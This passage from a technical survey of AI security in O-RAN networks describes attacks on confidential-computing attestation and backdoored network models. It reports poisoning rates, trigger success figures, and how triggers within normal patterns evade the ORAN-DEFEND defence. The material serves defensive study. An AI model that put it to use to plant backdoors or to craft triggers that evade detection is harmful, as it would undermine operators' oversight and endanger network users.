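Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that the third attack, also called TEE.fail, works on current DDR5 servers and costs less than $1,000. They built their equipment with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. An earlier estimate for such equipment was about $170,000.

TEE.fail exploits the processor's memory encryption, which always gives the same result for the same data at the same address. An attacker who can't read the data can therefore still see when a value repeats. When Intel's attestation software signs something, it looks up a series of entries in a table of prepared values, and a secret number determines which ones. The attackers recorded the encrypted form of each entry and then watched which ones the software looked up. If the table had 16 entries, for example, each lookup would reveal four bits of the secret number,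 so 64 lookups would reveal a 256-bit number. The attackers could then calculate the signing key from the secret number.

With the key, the researchers could sign a report for any software on any computer. They also passed off an NVIDIA report from somebody else's machine as their own, and ran GPU programs that appeared to be protected but were not. An operator that trusted such a report would be sending its training data to an unprotected server.

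With their device, Chuang and colleagues could observe only one memory channel, so they had to change the operating system to put the right data on it. An attacker would therefore need control of the server's software as well as its hardware.

Intel and AMD both consider these attacks out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position on the two earlier attacks, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. For Battering RAM, SecurityWeek reports that Intel recommended physical protection and pointed to a memory-encryption feature in some of its processors that might help. The researchers told SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update could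 fix the flaw.

The reason is that the encryption is built into the processor. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says that Intel's older protection for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write. Intel gave that up to expand the protected area from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Manufacturers sometimes fix problems they call out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a different physical attack, on the company's security processor, for which AMD released updates in December 2025.

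Two attacks published in 2026 are harder to dismiss because they needed no physical access. In Fabricked, described by Tom's Hardware, a malicious cloud provider changes the server's start-up firmware so that it skips two steps that lock the memory-routing settings. The provider can then read protected memory and forge reports. AMD's rules treat that firmware as untrusted, so its protections are meant to withstand this attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to use software alone to extract the secret from which an AMD EPYC Milan processor derives its attestation keys. A compromised server of that generation could presumably still send a valid report.

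### Are cell sites within the manufacturers' assumptions?

The protection that server trusted execution environments (TEEs) give in data centres mostly does not extend to cell sites, at least against physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues write that server TEEs are designed for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention restricted entry, vetted technicians and separate management networks as normal data-centre measures. A cell site, however, may be a locked rooftop cabinet that several contractors can open.

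NVIDIA's assumptions cover slightly more attacks. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA assumes that an attacker may tamper with the connection between processor and GPU or remove the GPU, and excludes only sophisticated attacks such as opening the chip. But NVIDIA's protection depends on the processor's, so in practice it is limited to the narrower protection that Intel or AMD promises.

An attacker at a cell site could also take the server away and work on it elsewhere. The operator would notice the outage but might attribute it to a power fault or an ordinary theft. If the operator's central store sends models to any machine with a valid report, the attacker could use one extracted key to collect models meant for other sites.

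Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from processors known to be in secure places. Blockchain projects struggle to do this because strangers supply their servers, but a network operator knows which server it put in which cabinet. The operator could let each server fetch only its own model, and revoke that permission as soon as the server goes missing. This would limit the loss to one site, though it wouldn't protect the model already on the stolen server. Training is rarely urgent, so there is little reason to do it at a cell site.

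Some of the hardware planned for cell sites may not support confidential computing. Several AI-RAN prototypes use the GH200, which has an NVIDIA processor, but Nertney and Mandakolathur list only Intel and AMD processors as supported. The RTX A6000 used in the Rowhammer tests predates Hopper, the first NVIDIA GPU generation to support confidential computing.

### Testing what a model does

An operator can also test a model's behaviour, wherever the model came from. The simplest test is a benchmark, a set of inputs with known answers. Chen and colleagues' backdoored models would pass most benchmarks. When the researchers poisoned 15% of the training samples, the model gave the correct answer for 98.4% of ordinary signals, but the attacker's chosen answer for 94.2% of signals with the trigger. With 50% poisoned, the figures were 96.9% and 98.0%.

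A benchmark reveals a backdoor only if its inputs happen to include the trigger. If one input in a million contains the trigger by chance, a test with 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of including it. Benchmarks can still detect cruder damage, such as a bit flip that reduces a model to guessing.

Model forensics means examining a suspicious model, usually after something has gone wrong. Chen and colleagues examined the values in their network's last hidden layer and found that signals with the trigger formed a separate group. A detector based on this was right 98.97% of the time, but they trained it on signals with the trigger, which an operator wouldn't normally have.

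Another cited detector, for a system that transmits the meaning of a message instead of its exact contents, needs only clean examples. It found every poisoned sample and classified about 96.5% to 97.0% of all samples correctly. Its errors were therefore all false alarms, affecting about 3.0% to 3.5% of all samples.

### How ORAN-DEFEND works

Uddin and colleagues built ORAN-DEFEND against their own four backdoors. It cleans the measurements before the xApp reads them, and doesn't examine the model. The idea is that a cell's measurements normally rise and fall together, so a reading that breaks this pattern may contain a trigger.

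If two measurements are always about equal in normal use, clean readings lie along the line where the first equals the second. When a trigger changes a reading from (2, 2) to (3, 1), ORAN-DEFEND moves it to the nearest point on the line, (2, 2), which removes the trigger. The distance it moves the reading, about 1.4, serves as a warning signal. But if the trigger changes (2, 2) to (0, 0), the new reading is already on the line, so ORAN-DEFEND leaves it unchanged and the warning signal is zero.

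Uddin and colleagues used 16,482 readings from the Colosseum network emulator and set aside 30% of them for validation and testing. Each reading contained 160 numbers, from eight measurements over 20 time steps. They calculated the 20 main patterns of variation from 2,048 clean readings and kept only those patterns in each new reading. For each attack, they ran 80 episodes of 50 decisions.

In the main test, ORAN-DEFEND restored essentially all of the xApp's lost score and prevented at least 99.5% of the harmful decisions. Its detection score, AUROC, was between 0.98 and 1.00, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen reading with the trigger looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one.

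These results overstate how well the defence works, because Uddin and colleagues built the triggers to lie entirely outside the normal patterns, where the defence removes them. They also ran a harder test in which the trigger changed the measurements freely. The table includes an alternative they tried, an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce normal readings.

| Backdoor method | Share of the trigger outside normal patterns | Lost score restored by ORAN-DEFEND's main method | Lost score restored by the autoencoder |
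|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0% | 100% |

The main method failed against three of the four backdoors, and its warning signal became little better than chance. For TrojDRL, readings with the trigger tended to look more normal than clean ones. The autoencoder did much better, but it is an extra model that the operator has to train and protect.

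The defence needs clean set-up data. When a tenth of the set-up readings contained the free-ranging trigger, recovery from BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero, because the defence had learned to treat the trigger as normal. An operator would need to collect the set-up readings in an isolated test cell, since an attacker may already have written to the live database.

### False alarms and lost performance

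Uddin and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate. They set the alarm at a level that 1% of the clean set-up readings exceed, so 1% is a reasonable first guess. For an xApp that makes ten decisions a second, that would be:

10 × 86,400 × 0.01 = 8,640 false alarms a day

Nobody could investigate that many alarms. An operator might instead let the defence clean the readings silently and call an engineer only when alarms come in long runs. A football match could still cause such a run if the clean data didn't include a match.

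The xApp's score after cleaning was within 0.05 of normal, but the test could hardly have shown a loss in performance because the xApp had only two choices. Ignoring the xApp and always choosing the normal action would have given a perfect result. A real xApp picks among many useful actions, and discarding part of its measurements might lead it to pick worse ones.

Uddin and colleagues didn't measure the extra delay, but it should be well under a millisecond on a modern processor, because cleaning a reading takes about 2 × 160 × 20 = 6,400 multiplications.

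They also didn't test an attacker who knows about the defence and designs a trigger to get past it. The harder test comes close to this for the main method, since it shows that a trigger within the normal patterns gets through. It doesn't for the autoencoder, because nobody chose those triggers to fool it. An attacker could look for a trigger that resembles an ordinary spell of bad reception. Until somebody tries this, the figures of 95–100% are best read as results against an attacker who hasn't adapted to the defence.

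### Zero-trust rules for pipelines and applications

Many of the attacks in the radio testbeds needed write access to a shared database. Under zero-trust rules, an application gets only the access its job requires, and the system checks its identity on every request. An xApp that detects interference could read measurements but not change them. In the AIMLFW example, the script that loads cell reports could use a token that only allows it to add records, instead of the administrator's token.

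Chiu suggests enforcing such rules at the gateways through which applications reach the RIC, in the O-Cloud's controls on what may run, and in the program that gives each application its permissions. The operator would write the rules centrally, in the SMO. In one of Chiu's examples, an employee tries to give an xApp too many permissions, and the system would refuse the change unless somebody else had approved it and the records showed the approval.

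These rules limit what an intruder can do with one stolen password, and several of the live attacks spread through stolen passwords. They don't help when the attacker controls a component that legitimately needs to write data. A base station that reports false byte counts, or an rApp that prepares data for others, would pass every check.

Checking an application before admitting it can take minutes without harming anyone. Checks on individual messages have to fit within the control loop. Katsis and colleagues stress that zero trust for O-RAN must work at the speed of the radio network, but neither they nor Chiu give measured delays. If each check took 5 milliseconds, ten checks would lengthen the loop of the faster interference xApp that Chiejina and colleagues tested from 55.8 to about 106 milliseconds, still far below the one-second limit. A loop that has to finish in 10 milliseconds would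 lose half its time to a single check. For the fastest loops, it would probably be better to check an application once and give it a permission that expires after a few minutes.

The table lists a defence as tested only if someone has measured how well it works against an attack. The table includes error-correcting codes (ECC), which correct isolated bit flips, and robust aggregation, which limits the effect of unusual updates in federated learning.

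| Defence | Tested against | Proposed against | Main routes left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed model files | No test on a network model | Altered stored weights | Altered data, altered training code, altered computation, theft |
| SBOMs, build records and the assurance rubric | Worked through on paper only | Altered training code, altered stored weights | Altered data, altered computation, theft |
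| Watermarks | Replacement of a model that recognises radio devices | Theft, by tracing copies | Altered data, altered training code, small changes to weights |
| Confidential computing and attestation | Theft and altered computation, with successful attacks in 2025 and 2026 | Altered training code | Altered data, loss of service |
| Benchmark tests | Backdoors, which mostly escaped notice | Crude damage to a model | Theft, loss of service, hidden triggers |
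| ORAN-DEFEND | Backdoors from altered training, on recorded data | The same backdoors on a live RIC | Triggers within normal patterns, theft, loss of service |
| Zero-trust access rules | No measurements | Altered data, altered training code, altered stored weights, theft | False data from a legitimate source, altered computation |
| ECC | Altered computation, from isolated bit flips | None | Several flips in one block, and every other route |
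| Robust aggregation | False updates in federated learning | None | A dishonest majority, altered computation, theft |
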